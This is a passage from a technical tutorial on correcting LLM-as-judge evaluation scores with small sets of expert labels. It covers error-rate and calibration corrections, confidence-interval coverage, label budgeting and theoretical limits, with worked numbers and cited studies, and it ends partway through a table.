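That is twice the ratio in the table above, probably because the *estimated* J sometimes lands close to zero with so few labels. The Rogan-Gladen estimate also had considerable bias with 20 labels. The best simulated judge had a J of only 0.6, so these simulations don't show how small the gap becomes with a very accurate judge.

Chen and colleagues found a similar result in Arena votes. The 90% Rogan-Gladen intervals contained the true win rate every time, but their average widths were between 0.76 and 0.96, so they excluded little of the possible range from 0 to 1. The tuned correction's intervals were about a third as wide.

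### What each method assumes is stable

All these precision results require labels that are a random draw from the responses under evaluation. Suppose instead that the evaluator deliberately collected 50 acceptable and 50 unacceptable responses to study the judge's mistakes, while 60% of the policy's responses are acceptable. The same data then favour the other method:

| Method | What must be the same in the labelled sample and the full set | Estimate (truth 0.60) |
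|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | Share of acceptable responses | 0.50 |
| Plain residual correction | Mean residual | 0.55 |
| Tuned correction or calibration | Mean outcome for each verdict | 0.53 |
| Error-rate correction | Sensitivity and specificity | 0.60 |

The judge makes mistakes at the same rates in both sets, but the probability that a passed response is acceptable differs. In the balanced sample, 45 of the 65 passed responses are acceptable, or 69%. In the full set it is 77%, because a larger share of the responses are acceptable overall. The calibration function learned from the balanced sample therefore underestimates the probability that a response in the full set is acceptable, whether the judge passes or fails it.

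If the labelled sample's share of acceptable responses is off, the plain correction leaves a fraction 1 − J of that error and the tuned correction leaves 1 − r², where r is the correlation in the labelled sample. The tuned correction usually leaves more of the error because it gives more weight to the labelled average.

Lee and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a simulation where the true rate was 0.50 and the share of correct responses in the labelled samples ranged from 0.25 to 0.75. Only the error-rate correction stayed unbiased. If the judge had the same error rates as in their other simulations, the formulas imply that when that share was 0.25, the plain correction's estimate was 0.10 too low and calibration's was 0.18 too low.

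This simulation held the judge's error rates fixed, as the Rogan-Gladen correction requires. Real error rates can change even when the share of acceptable responses doesn't. Suppose a judge catches 90% of blatant failures and 30% of subtle ones. A labelled sample with equal numbers of each gives a specificity of 0.60, but if 80% of the failures in the full set are subtle, the true specificity there is 0.42. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and 60% of responses acceptable, the judge passes 77.2% of the full set. The Rogan-Gladen correction then estimates that 74.4% are acceptable, which is 14.4 points too high. The plain residual correction, using labels with the right share of acceptable responses, gives 67.2%, which is 7.2 points too high. The Rogan-Gladen error is twice as large because that correction divides by J, which the labelled sample puts at 0.5.

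Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a judge's mistakes may depend on response length, style or prompt type. They suggest estimating the error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting within each group and then combining the results. This divides an already small set of labels further.

For a fixed policy with randomly chosen labels, all four quantities in the table are stable on average, so the tuned correction is the better default. The error-rate correction is better when the labels come from a separate collection with a different share of good responses and there is good reason to think the judge's mistakes are otherwise the same.

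### A test on exam questions

Fiedler examined how these corrections fail in practice, using multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered 1,290 mathematics and 717 biology questions. A judge read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The answer key supplied the true outcome. A random third of the questions were the labelled sample, and the rest were the test set.

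In biology, with Mistral Large as the judge, the results were as follows (95% intervals in brackets):

| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.766 | 0.718 |
| Youden's J | 0.094 | 0.382 |
| Raw pass rate | 0.699 | 0.826 |
| Error-rate correction, own labels | 0.575 (0.000 to 1.000) | 0.577 (0.381 to 0.700) |
| Tuned residual correction, own labels | 0.806 (0.755 to 0.855) | 0.665 (0.611 to 0.715) |

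For Gemma, J was so close to zero that the Rogan-Gladen interval covered every possible value. The tuned correction was closer to the true value for both models, though its interval for Qwen narrowly excluded it. These figures come from one random split of the questions, so some of the errors may be due to chance.

The worst failure came from estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity on one model and applying them to another. Fiedler did this with Qwen's labels and got an accuracy of 0.244 for Gemma. The estimated difference between the models was −0.330 (interval −0.493 to −0.194), but Gemma was actually 0.048 better.

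The judge passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. The formula used Qwen's sensitivity, so it counted many of Gemma's correct answers as wrong, and dividing by a J of 0.38 magnified the error.

A large gap between the two values of J gave advance warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the 95% interval for the gap included zero. The true difference in accuracy between the models in mathematics was only 0.003, but the correction with shared labels estimated it as −0.089, with an interval that excluded zero. The tuned correction, with labels for each model, estimated it as −0.007.

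Fiedler also simulated two models whose true accuracies differed by 5 points. When J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, correcting both with the same labels gave a larger error and lower coverage than using the raw pass rates. He recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J with their intervals, separately for each model, and making a weaker claim when J is low. Even a good J doesn't show that the estimate is right.

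### Testing a failure rate against a limit

Sometimes a company only needs to know whether the share of unacceptable responses is below a limit, such as 10%. It can test this without dividing by J. The evaluator works out what share of responses the judge would fail if exactly 10% were unacceptable, then checks whether the share it actually failed is clearly lower.

Suppose the expert labelled 60 responses acceptable and 40 unacceptable. The judge passed 57 of the 60 and failed 32 of the 40, so its sensitivity is 0.95 and its specificity is 0.80. At the 10% limit, the judge would fail 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 12.5% of responses.

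If the error rates were known exactly, an observed rate below 11.3% among 2,000 responses would be enough to reject a failure rate of 10% or more at the 5% significance level. Allowing for uncertainty in the error rates lowers that cut-off to about 8.0%. The policy would then need a true failure rate of about 4% to have an even chance of passing. Most of the lost power comes from uncertainty about the sensitivity, because three mistakes in 60 labels give an imprecise estimate of a 5% error rate. With so few mistakes, the normal approximation behind these cut-offs is also rough, so an exact method would be safer for a release decision.

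A poor judge is less dangerous in this test than in the Rogan-Gladen formula. As J approaches zero, the share of responses we expect the judge to fail becomes the same for every true failure rate. The test then rarely approves any policy, good or bad, but it doesn't produce a wildly wrong number. The test still depends on stable error rates, because if the judge misses a larger share of failures in the full set than it did in the labelled sample, the test can approve a policy that exceeds the limit.

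### Putting bounds on the judge's errors

Adding outside knowledge about the judge can also steady the estimate. Maximum likelihood finds the true rate, sensitivity and specificity that make the observed verdicts and labels most probable. In the opening example, if we treat the 100 labels as a random draw from the 2,000 responses, it gives a policy value of 0.53, the same as the tuned correction. It estimates the specificity at 0.54 instead of 0.60, because the judge passed a larger share of the full set than of the labelled sample.

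Now suppose that earlier audits convince the evaluator that the judge's specificity is at least 0.70. The labels gave an estimate of 0.60, but its interval extends to 0.72, so the labels are compatible with this bound. Constrained maximum likelihood considers only values that satisfy the bound. It gives a specificity of 0.70, a sensitivity of about 0.95 and a policy value of 0.61. The policy value rises because, if the judge passes at most 30% of bad responses, more of the responses must be good to produce a pass rate of 70%.

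The bound moved the estimate by 8 points with no new labels. A correct bound can make up for a shortage of labels and keep J away from zero. But if the true specificity is 0.60, the bound introduces an error that more judge verdicts can't remove and the interval won't reflect. A bound of 0.50 would have changed nothing, because the unconstrained estimate of 0.54 already satisfies it. An evaluator who uses a tighter bound should report the result with and without it, so readers can see how much the result depends on that assumption.

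## Which confidence intervals contain the truth as often as they claim?

In the running example, the 2,000 judge scores have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The textbook 95% interval for their mean is 0.80 ± 1.96 × 0.25/√2,000, or 0.789 to 0.811. The policy value is almost certainly outside this interval, since the estimate from the labels is about 0.69.

The formula works, but for the mean of S. As the sample grows, the interval narrows around that value, while the judge's bias stays the same. Suppose the judge overrates this policy by exactly 0.11. The interval then contains the policy value this often:

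| Responses scored | Margin of error | Coverage of the policy value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.110 | 50% |
| 50 | 0.069 | 12% |
| 100 | 0.049 | 0.7% |
| 2,000 | 0.011 | 0% |

Even a much smaller bias can make the interval miss the true value too often. With 2,000 responses and a judge that is off by only 0.01, the interval contains the true value 57% of the time.

In Landesberg and Narayan's Arena experiment, the raw-score intervals missed the true value in all 50 repetitions. The paper also reports an *interval score*, which is the width of a 95% interval plus 40 times the distance by which it misses the true value, so lower is better. The raw-score intervals scored 2.96 on average, which means they missed by about 0.07. The calibrated intervals scored 0.054.

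### Two sources of error

Calibration removes most of the bias but adds a new source of uncertainty, because the evaluator has to estimate the calibration function f from a few labels. Landesberg and Narayan therefore split the variance of a calibrated estimate in two:

total variance = evaluation variance + calibration variance

The *evaluation variance* is the variance that would remain if f were known exactly. It depends on which prompts and responses are in the sample, and it shrinks as the judge scores more of them. The *calibration variance* comes from fitting f to a particular set of labels, and it shrinks only with more labels.

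With the tuned line from the running example, the calibrated scores have a variance of 0.0306, so the evaluation variance is 0.0306/2,000 = 0.000015. The residuals have a variance of 0.0319, so the calibration variance is about 0.0319/100 = 0.000319. The square root of their sum is 0.0183, the standard error found earlier, and the interval runs from 0.657 to 0.729.

An evaluator who treats the fitted line as exact would use only the first part. Her standard error would be 0.0039 and her interval 0.685 to 0.701, with a coverage of about 33%. If she scored 20,000 responses but kept the same 100 labels, the coverage would drop to 11%, just as it drops for the raw mean when more responses are scored.

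According to the paper's text, calibration accounts for over 50% of the variance when 5% of responses have labels, while a figure for 1,000 prompts shows about 90%. When every response has a label, the share is 0% in the text, because no calibration is needed, but about 30% in the figure, because the estimator still fits a function. The figure matches the method more closely. In the running example, 51% of the variance would still be in the second part if every response had a label, because the fitted line would still depend on the noise in the grades.

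### Standard errors clustered by prompt

Like the results for a single search query, several responses to the same prompt are not independent. A *clustered* standard error allows for this by adding up the deviations within each prompt before squaring them:

variance = (1/n²) × Σ over prompts [Σ over that prompt's responses (f(Sᵢ) − mean)]²

If 500 prompts each receive four responses, and the calibrated scores of any two responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the clustered standard error is √(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.58 times the ordinary one. With one response per prompt, the two standard errors are the same.

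Clustering calibrated scores this way accounts for the sampling of prompts and the similarity of responses to the same prompt, but it still treats f as known. In the Arena experiment, each policy answered each prompt once, so clustering could not change the interval around a single policy's mean.

### The delete-one-fold jackknife

The *jackknife* measures the calibration variance by checking how much the estimate moves when some labels are missing:

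1. Divide the labelled responses into K groups, or folds.
2. Leave out one fold, refit the calibration function to the rest, and recompute the policy's mean over all n responses.
3. Repeat for each fold, which gives K estimates.
4. Add up their squared differences from their own mean and multiply by (K − 1)/K.

Suppose five folds of 20 labels give estimates of 0.701, 0.686, 0.697, 0.679 and 0.702. Their mean is 0.693, and the squared differences add up to 0.000406. Multiplying by 4/5 gives a calibration variance of 0.000325. This is four times the average squared difference, because any two refits share most of their labels and so differ less than fits to separate samples would. Adding the evaluation variance of 0.000015 gives a standard error of 0.0184.

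The jackknife therefore accounts for both kinds of variance, but it does not change the estimate. If the estimate is the plain average of calibrated scores, it still has the bias that the residual term is meant to remove, and an interval of the right width around it will still miss the true value too often.

A small K also weakens the interval, because a variance computed from five numbers is very uncertain and the multiplier of 1.96 doesn't account for that. For roughly normal estimates, the multiplier should be 2.78 with five folds. Using 1.96 instead lowers coverage from 95% to about 88%, even without any bias.

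### The bootstrap with refitting

Landesberg and Narayan recommend a bootstrap that repeats the whole analysis on resampled data:

1. Draw prompts at random with replacement, keeping each prompt's responses, scores and labels together, until there are as many as in the original sample.
2. If the draw contains too few labels to fit a calibration function, draw again.
3. Refit the calibration function, including the cross-fitted versions.
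4. Recompute the residual-corrected estimate.
5. Repeat 2,000 times and use the spread of the results, for example their middle 95%, as the interval.

Refitting f in step 3 is essential because resampling only the calibrated scores from a single fit gives roughly the clustered standard error again, with the same low coverage. Isotonic regression is fast, so refitting 2,000 times takes little compute compared with generating the responses.

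Resampling shows how far the estimate varies but doesn't remove a bias, which is why the procedure uses the residual-corrected estimate from the start. The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Sampling of prompts | Fitting of f | Bias of the plain calibrated average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered standard error | yes | no | no |
| Clustered error plus jackknife | yes | yes | no |
| Bootstrap with refitting and residual correction | yes | yes | yes |

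None of these confidence intervals accounts for errors caused by labels that were not a random sample, a judge that changed during the study, or an expert who graded the wrong thing.

### Coverage in the Arena experiment

Landesberg and Narayan compared the methods in eight settings. The figures are the percentages of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true value:

| Prompts | Share labelled | Clustered | Jackknife | Bootstrap (2,000 rounds) |
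|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5% | 21 | 85 | 93 |
| 250 | 25% | 43 | 86 | 97 |
| 500 | 5% | 28 | 89 | 97 |
| 500 | 25% | 40 | 84 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 21 | 75 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 25% | 35 | 83 | 95 |
| 2,500 | 5% | 15 | 70 | 97 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 52 | 85 | 99 |

The clustered intervals contain the truth about as rarely as the variance split implies. If the judge's correlation with the labels is 0.39, as in the public Arena sample, intervals that leave out the calibration variance should contain the truth about 15% of the time with 5% of responses labelled and 32% of the time with 25% labelled. The observed rates are 15% to 28% and 35% to 52%, respectively.

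The jackknife accounts for most of the missing variance, but its intervals still contain the truth less often than they claim in every setting, with coverage between 70% and 89%. With 5% of responses labelled, coverage was lower at 2,500 prompts than at 250. More data would not normally make a variance estimate worse, so the drop suggests that the point estimate is biased and that the intervals become too narrow to cover the bias, though chance could explain part of it.

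The bootstrap intervals contained the truth 93% to 99% of the time. Using 500 bootstrap rounds instead of 2,000 changed this coverage by at most 2 percentage points. With 50 repetitions per setting, chance could explain most of the differences among the bootstrap figures, but not the gaps between the three methods.

The paper's main results table lists coverage of 85.0% for the calibrated estimate and 86.1% for the version with response length. These figures match the jackknife. The 95% in the paper's summary applies instead to the bootstrap with the residual correction.

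Coverage also has to be considered alongside interval width. One method in the experiment reweighted the base policy's logged responses to imitate the other policies. Its intervals contained the truth 98% of the time, but they were so wide that its interval score was 0.74, almost 14 times that of the calibrated estimate.

Two choices make these results easier to achieve than they would be in a real evaluation. The coverage figures leave out the deliberately unhelpful policy, for which the calibration function learned on the base policy is wrong. They also use GPT-5's scores as the truth, so "95% coverage" means that 95% of the intervals contained GPT-5's average score. Landesberg and Narayan add that the randomness in those scores may make the figures conservative.

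### Analytic intervals

The current *CJE* software no longer uses the bootstrap unless the user asks for it. Its default intervals are analytic, meaning they come from a formula instead of resampling. They are clustered by prompt and account for the uncertainty of fitting the calibration function.

A formula can do this if it uses each response's full contribution φ, which includes the residuals, and not just its calibrated score. The formula adds the contributions within each prompt, squares each sum, adds the squares and divides by n². The result accounts for both label noise and the sampling of prompts. With one response per prompt, this is the earlier calculation that gave 0.0183.

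The *CJE* documentation reports a corrected rerun of the Arena experiment with the default intervals. Average coverage was 93.9% for the calibrated estimate and 95.6% for the version with response length, across 25 combinations of sample size and label share with 50 repetitions each. If the repetitions are independent, each average over these 1,250 runs has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so both are close to the claimed 95%. Coverage for individual combinations could still be worse than the average. GPT-5's judgments again served as the truth, and the documentation describes the experiment as a "model-reference study, not human validation".

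The documentation's introductory example shows that such an interval can leave out a source of error. The example has two invented policies with 20 scored responses each, and ten labels, all for the first policy's responses. The first policy gets an interval from 0.696 to 0.876. The second has no labels but gets a narrower interval, from 0.766 to 0.882. This second interval assumes that the first policy's calibration function also holds for the second policy, and the software prints a warning that the interval does not cover the risk that this assumption is wrong.

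### When the labelled sample is very small

All these intervals rely on the estimate being roughly normally distributed. This is a good approximation for an average of many labels, but it can be very inaccurate with few labels, especially when most outcomes are the same.

Suppose an expert would accept 95% of a policy's responses and labels 20 of them. The chance that she accepts all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If she does, the estimated pass rate is 100% and the estimated standard deviation is 0, so the 95% normal interval contains only 100% and misses the true rate. The 95% Wilson interval for the same result runs from 84% to 100%. Across all possible results, the normal interval contains the true rate only 64% of the time, compared with 92% for the Wilson interval.

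Graded outcomes cause similar trouble near the ends of the scale. If 20 grades have a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.12, the usual t interval (which replaces 1.96 with a slightly larger multiplier to suit the sample size) runs from 0.894 to 1.006, past the highest possible grade. Its lower limit is also too high, because most samples from a skewed distribution like this contain few of the rare bad grades, so they overestimate the mean and underestimate the spread.

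A *logit-t interval* deals with this by working on the log-odds scale, ln[mean/(1 − mean)], which has no upper or lower limit. The log-odds of 0.95 is 2.94. Its standard error is 0.565, which is the ordinary standard error divided by 0.95 × 0.05, and the t multiplier for 20 labels is 2.09. The interval for the log-odds is 1.76 to 4.13, which converts back to 0.853 to 0.984. This interval stays between 0 and 1 and extends further towards the low grades that the sample may have missed.

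Arawjo tested many such intervals for plain averages, without any correction for a judge. His simulations covered 12 pass rates from 2% to 98%, 14 distributions of continuous scores and 13 of ratings from 1 to 5, with 2,000 repetitions per setting. The table shows coverage in percent:

| Outcome | Interval | Average | With 15 responses | With 100 responses | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
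| Pass/fail | Percentile bootstrap | 82.5 | 69.4 | 91.4 | 16.6 |
| Pass/fail | t | 83.7 | 72.2 | 91.4 | 16.6 |
| Pass/fail | Wilson | 95.3 | 95.6 | 94.6 | 90.8 |
| Continuous, 0 to 1 | Percentile bootstrap | 90.7 | 86.2 | 94.0 | 37.4 |
| Continuous, 0 to 1 | t | 91.4 | 87.9 | 94.0 | 37.6 |
| Continuous, 0 to 1 | Logit-t | 95.1 | 95.4 | 95.1 | 90.4 |
| Rating, 1 to 5 | Percentile bootstrap | 93.5 | 92.1 | 94.6 | 83.4 |
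| Rating, 1 to 5 | t | 94.7 | 94.5 | 95.0 | 92.7 |
| Rating, 1 to 5 | Logit-t | 95.6 | 96.1 | 95.2 | 93.8 |

He recommends the Wilson interval for pass/fail outcomes and the logit-t interval for graded ones, and his software package, evalstats, selects them automatically. When every score is identical, the logit-t interval would have no width, so the package uses an exact interval for proportions instead.

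Extreme distributions lower the bootstrap's average coverage. Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results. With 15 pass/fail items, the bootstrap's coverage was 85.5% on these samples, compared with 69.4% in the simulations. The Wilson interval's coverage was 96.1% on the same benchmark samples.

He advises against the bootstrap below 100 items, but it worked with as few as 12 or 13 labels in the Arena results, where the outcomes were different. GPT-5's scores were spread over a 100-point scale and most policies averaged around 0.75, so almost any handful of labels showed some variation. Arawjo's ratings from 1 to 5 are also fairly spread out, and the percentile bootstrap reached 92% coverage on them with 15 responses. The bootstrap is riskiest when bad outcomes are rare, as in the earlier specificity example, and refitting the calibration function for each resample doesn't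 help.

A clustered standard error tends to be too small when there are few prompts, even if there are many responses. For example, 2,000 responses from 20 prompts provide only 20 independent sums. Using the t multiplier for 20 units, 2.09, partly corrects this. The *CJE* software also requires labels on at least four prompts. With fewer, it returns only the raw judge mean and marks it "UNCALIBRATED".

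### Prediction-powered inference with few labels

The tuned correction can do worse than the labels alone when the evaluator estimates λ, the weight on the judge's scores, from few labels. Arawjo observes this problem with 15 to 50 labels and adds that the usual interval treats the estimated λ as exact.

His remedy has two parts. The first steadies the weight by mixing the estimated λ with a target τ:

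weight = w × λ + (1 − w) × τ, where w = m/(m + 20)

To find τ, the software resamples the labelled pairs 800 times, re-estimates λ each time, and takes the share of estimates that are at least 0.5. τ is therefore close to 1 when the judge looks informative in nearly every resample. If 20 labels give λ = 0.7 and τ = 0.89, then w is 0.5 and the weight is 0.80. If the ideal weight is 0.7, using 0.80 raises the variance by only about 2%. With 100 labels, w is 0.83, so the weight depends mostly on the estimate of λ.

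The second part widens the interval to allow for uncertainty in the weight λ. The extra variance is the variance of the estimated λ multiplied by (S̄ᵤ − S̄ₘ)², where S̄ᵤ is the mean score of the unlabelled responses and S̄ₘ is the mean score of the labelled ones. When the two means are equal, λ doesn't affect the estimate, so uncertainty in λ adds no variance.

For averages of graded scores, the software also guards against labelled responses that were not chosen at random. If the judge's mean score differs between labelled and unlabelled responses by more than chance would explain, the software moves the weight λ towards 1. A gap of two standard errors moves it halfway, for example from 0.7 to 0.85. This fits the earlier finding that the plain correction (λ = 1) usually leaves less of the error when the labelled sample has the wrong share of good responses. The adjustment can only detect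 differences that show up in the judge's scores.

With these changes, the corrected Wilson and logit-t intervals had coverage close to 95% or higher, both in simulations and on real judge data. Arawjo's package still doesn't report corrected statistics when a condition has fewer than 15 labels, and he advises aiming for 30.

In such small samples, perfect agreement between the judge and the expert can make the interval too narrow. Suppose a judge passes 90% of 2,000 responses and agrees with the expert on all 30 labelled ones. Every residual is zero, so the correction treats the judge as flawless and gives an interval from 88.7% to 91.3%. But a judge that is wrong 5% of the time would also agree with the expert on all 30 responses in 21% of samples.

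For this case, Arawjo suggests adding two invented labelled responses, one the judge wrongly passes and one it wrongly fails. The mean residual stays at zero, but the residuals now have a variance of about 2/32. The standard error rises to 0.045, and the interval becomes 81% to 99%. He advises disclosing the invented responses. The package did not yet make this adjustment automatically when he published the paper.

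### An interval for one response

A confidence interval for the policy value is of very little use for predicting the grade of any single response. In the running example, the policy's mean grade is probably between 0.657 and 0.729, but many individual grades fall far outside that range. A *prediction interval* is a range that should contain the grade of one new response, given its judge score.

With the tuned line, a response that scores 0.81 has a predicted grade of 0.70. The residuals have a standard deviation of 0.179, so if they are roughly normal, the 95% prediction interval is 0.70 ± 0.35. More labels would narrow the confidence interval for the mean towards zero but barely change the prediction interval, because it reflects how much grades differ among responses with the same score.

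The *CJE* documentation refers users who want to predict how a specific response will score to *conformal prediction*, a family of methods that does not need normal residuals. The simplest version works like this:

1. Fit the calibration function to half of the labels, here 50.
2. Compute the absolute residuals, |Y − f(S)|, on the other 50.
3. Sort them and take the 49th smallest. In general, with k residuals, this is number 0.95 × (k + 1), rounded up.
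4. For a new response, report f(S) plus or minus that value.

If the new response comes from the same policy and the same population of prompts, its residual is equally likely to have any rank among the 51. The chance that it is no larger than the 49th smallest of the other 50 is therefore at least 49/51, or 96%. This holds for any distribution of outcomes and any calibration function, although a poor fit makes the interval wider. The rule needs at least 19 residuals, because with 18 it would use the 19th smallest, which doesn't exist.

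The guarantee holds only on average over responses. If the judge is accurate on short responses and erratic on long ones, the intervals might contain 99% of the grades for short responses and 91% of those for long ones. An evaluator who cares about long responses has to compute the residuals for them separately, which requires enough labeled long responses.

Even a valid prediction interval can be too wide to act on. Suppose the 49th smallest residual is 0.37 and the company wants to release a response without human review only if its whole interval lies above 0.5. The highest possible score, 1, corresponds to a predicted grade of 0.83 and an interval that starts at 0.46, so no response would qualify. The same judge, with a correlation of 0.70, can still help estimate the policy's average to within 0.04 from 100 labels.

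## How many labels are needed, and which responses should get them?

The running example has 100 labels and 2,000 judge scores, but the same budget could buy a different mix. The best mix depends on the price of a label, the price of a judge score, and how well the scores predict the outcome.

### The square-root rule

For one policy's mean, rearranging the earlier variance formula for the tuned correction gives one term for labels and one for scores:

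variance = σ_Y² × [(1 − r²)/m + r²/n]

Suppose a judge score costs c_S and a label costs c_Y. A dollar spent on labels lowers the variance by about σ_Y²(1 − r²)/(c_Y m²), and a dollar spent on scores lowers it by about σ_Y²r²/(c_S n²). If one of these is larger, the evaluator gains by moving money towards it, so at the best mix they are equal. Solving for the ratio of labels to scores gives

m/n = √[(1 − r²)/r² × c_S/c_Y]

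Landesberg and Narayan derive a "square root law" of this form, with general variance terms in place of 1 − r² and r². The version with r follows from the variance formula by simple arithmetic and is not a published result. It applies only to estimating one policy's mean when the responses to label are chosen at random.

If a label costs 16 times as much as a score, as in the Arena experiment, the price term contributes a factor of 1/4. The rule then gives 0.255 for r = 0.70, or about one label for every four responses, and 0.59 for r = 0.39, or about six for every ten. More labels are needed when the judge's scores predict the outcome less well.

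At those prices, 2,000 scores and 100 labels cost as much as 3,600 scores. The table shows what else that budget could buy, with each result expressed as the number of labels that would give the same precision without a judge:

| Purchase | Worth in labels, r = 0.70 | Worth in labels, r = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 scores and 100 labels | 187 | 117 |
| 720 scores and 180 labels | 285 | 203 |
| 352 scores and 203 labels | 256 | 217 |
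| No scores and 225 labels | 225 | 225 |

At a price ratio of 16, the judge is worth paying for only if r is above 0.47. With r = 0.39, no mix beats spending the whole budget on labels. The original mix is worse than having no judge, even at r = 0.70.

Human experts usually cost far more than that. If a doctor's grade costs 400 times as much as a judge score, the rule gives one label per 20 responses at r = 0.70, and any judge with a correlation above 0.10 is worth its price. The cost of a score should include the cost of generating the response if the company would not have generated it otherwise. If the scores already exist, they cost nothing more, so the evaluator should use them all and spend the whole budget on labels.

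### Is 5% enough?

Landesberg and Narayan's headline results use labels on 5% of the base policy's responses. At 1,000 prompts and 50 labels, they attribute about 90% of the variance to calibration, so by their own rule the best share to label is about 17%. They acknowledge that they bought too few labels by this standard and say they chose 5% to save money.

Even labelling 17% of responses is probably too few. The 90% figure for calibration's share of the variance appears to come from the jackknife, whose intervals were too narrow in the same experiment. Another table in the paper shows that, with 5% of responses labelled, the standard deviation of the actual errors was about nine times the clustered standard error, which leaves out calibration. That would put calibration's share of the variance near 99% and the best share of responses to label near one half.

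The paper also advises spreading a fixed number of labels over more scored responses. Extra scores never hurt, but this advice doesn't account for their cost. The paper's *spend-balance rule* is a better guide. At the best mix of labels and scores, the share of the variance that comes from calibration equals the share of the budget spent on labels. In the running example, calibration causes 95% of the variance but labels take only 44% of the budget, so the evaluator should buy more labels.

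A target number of labels is better than a target percentage, because precision depends mostly on the number. Five per cent of 200 responses, for example, is only ten labels. In his tests on real judge data, Arawjo revealed between 5% and 40% of the human labels, but never fewer than 15.

Starting from the margin of error is easier. Without a judge, a 95% margin of 0.03 takes (1.96 × 0.25/0.03)² = 267 labels in the running example. With a judge at r = 0.70 and one label for every four responses, it takes 169 labels and 675 scores, which together cost 21% less if a label costs 16 times as much as a score. Halving the margin would quadruple the number of labels and scores needed.

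The evaluator needs an estimate of r before she can plan, and she can get one from a small labelled pilot. GLIDE's *Cost estimates available*, a tutorial for a Python package that combines expert labels with judge verdicts, calls this a burn-in sample and uses it to choose the labelling rate for the remaining conversations. A pilot of 30 labels gives only a rough estimate. If it shows r = 0.70, the 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 0.85, and the recommended labelling rate falls from 49% at the low end to 16% at the high end. Even so, if r really is 0.70, labelling 16% or 49% of conversations instead of the recommended 25% raises the cost of a given precision by only 4% to 7%.

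### Where the reported savings come from

Landesberg and Narayan report that calibration with 5% of responses labelled costs 8.8 times less than labelling everything for one policy, and 14 times less for five. Their price list is $55.00 for 25,000 GPT-5 labels and $3.50 for 25,000 judge scores. The second row of the table below applies those prices to a case that they don't list:

| Five policies, 5,000 prompts each | Labels | Scores | Total | Saving |
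|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label every response | $55.00 | none | $55.00 | none |
| Label 5% for each policy | $2.75 | $3.50 | $6.25 | 8.8-fold |
| Label 5% for one policy and reuse the calibration | $0.55 | $3.50 | $4.05 | 13.6-fold |
| Judge scores only | none | $3.50 | $3.50 | 15.7-fold |

Labeling only 5% of responses cuts the cost 8.8-fold. The saving would be 20-fold if scores were free, but each score costs a sixteenth as much as a label, so scoring every response costs more than labeling 5% of them. Reusing one policy's calibration for the other four raises the saving to 13.6-fold, assuming the calibration holds for them. That figure leaves out the labels needed to check this assumption, which the paper expects to add 10% to 20% at first. With 25% of responses labeled, the paper reports a 3.5-fold saving, but its prices imply 3.2-fold for a single policy.

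These savings are relative to labeling 5,000 responses per policy, which would give a much more precise estimate than 250 labels and a judge. By the variance formula, 250 labels and 5,000 judge scores estimate one policy's mean as precisely as 292 labels alone if r = 0.39, or 468 if r = 0.70. Those labels would cost $0.64 or $1.03, compared with $1.25 for the version with the judge, so at equal precision the 8.8-fold saving becomes a small loss.

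The paper's claim of near-oracle accuracy is about ranking the five policies, which takes less precision than estimating their values. Ranking accuracy was 99% in the headline configuration and 92% to 94% on average. Uncalibrated scores, which use no labels, ranked 91% of pairs correctly on average. Most of the ranking accuracy therefore comes from the judge and the gaps between the policies, and the labels are mainly useful for estimating the policies' values accurately.

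### A limit of twice the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. Their main result assumes that outcomes and judge verdicts are both pass or fail, and that the labels are a random sample. It holds even with an unlimited number of judge verdicts.

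The first step in their argument is that the best possible gain depends on the correlation r between verdict and outcome. With unlimited verdicts, m labels give at most the precision of m/(1 − r²) labels used alone, and the tuned correction reaches this limit. The second step is that r² can't exceed one half for such a judge.

On questions with two possible answers, a judge can grade by answering each question itself and passing the model's answer if the two agree. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If the judge is no more accurate than the model, it is right in at most half of these disagreements, so at most half of the answers it fails are wrong. For any judge whose verdicts correlate positively with the outcome, r² is at most the product of four shares: its sensitivity, its specificity, the share of its passes that are right and the share of its fails that are right. None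 of these can exceed 1, and the last is at most one half for this judge, so its r² is at most one half if its verdicts correlate positively with the outcome.

Most judges of this kind fall well short of the limit. Suppose the model and the judge each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly:

- If they are both wrong on 10 questions, r² is 0.14 and 100 labels are worth at most 116.
- If they never make the same mistake, r² is 0.375 and 100 labels are worth at most 160.

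The reduction in labels approaches a factor of two only when the judge and the model it evaluates are both almost always right and never wrong on the same item. In experiments on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, and MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations, Dorner and colleagues saw reductions above twofold only when state-of-the-art models judged much weaker ones. They also show that a high agreement rate doesn't guarantee a small bias or a large reduction in labels.

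Later methods exceed the limit only by changing the theorem's assumptions. A judge that has a reference answer or can run the code may be more accurate than the model it grades, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. Graded scores carry more information than verdicts, though Dorner and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version of the limit for them too. Constrained maximum likelihood, proposed in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), replaces some labels with outside knowledge of the judge's error rates. The theorem covers PPI++ and the calibration methods described earlier, so the limit applies to them whenever its assumptions hold. Another option is to choose the responses to label by a method other than simple random sampling, which the theorem assumes.

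### Hand-picked and volunteered labels

Targeted selection works only if the evaluator knows each response's chance of being selected. Suppose a reviewer in the running example draws 50 responses at random and then adds 50 that the judge seems to have overrated. The mean residual is −0.11 for the random half and −0.30 for the hand-picked half. Averaging all 100 residuals gives −0.205, so the corrected estimate is 0.80 − 0.205 = 0.595, instead of the 0.69 given by the random half alone.

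Ratings that users volunteer have the same problem. In this invented comparison, each version of an assistant gives 2,000 responses, and unhappy users are more likely to leave a rating:

| | Current version | New version |
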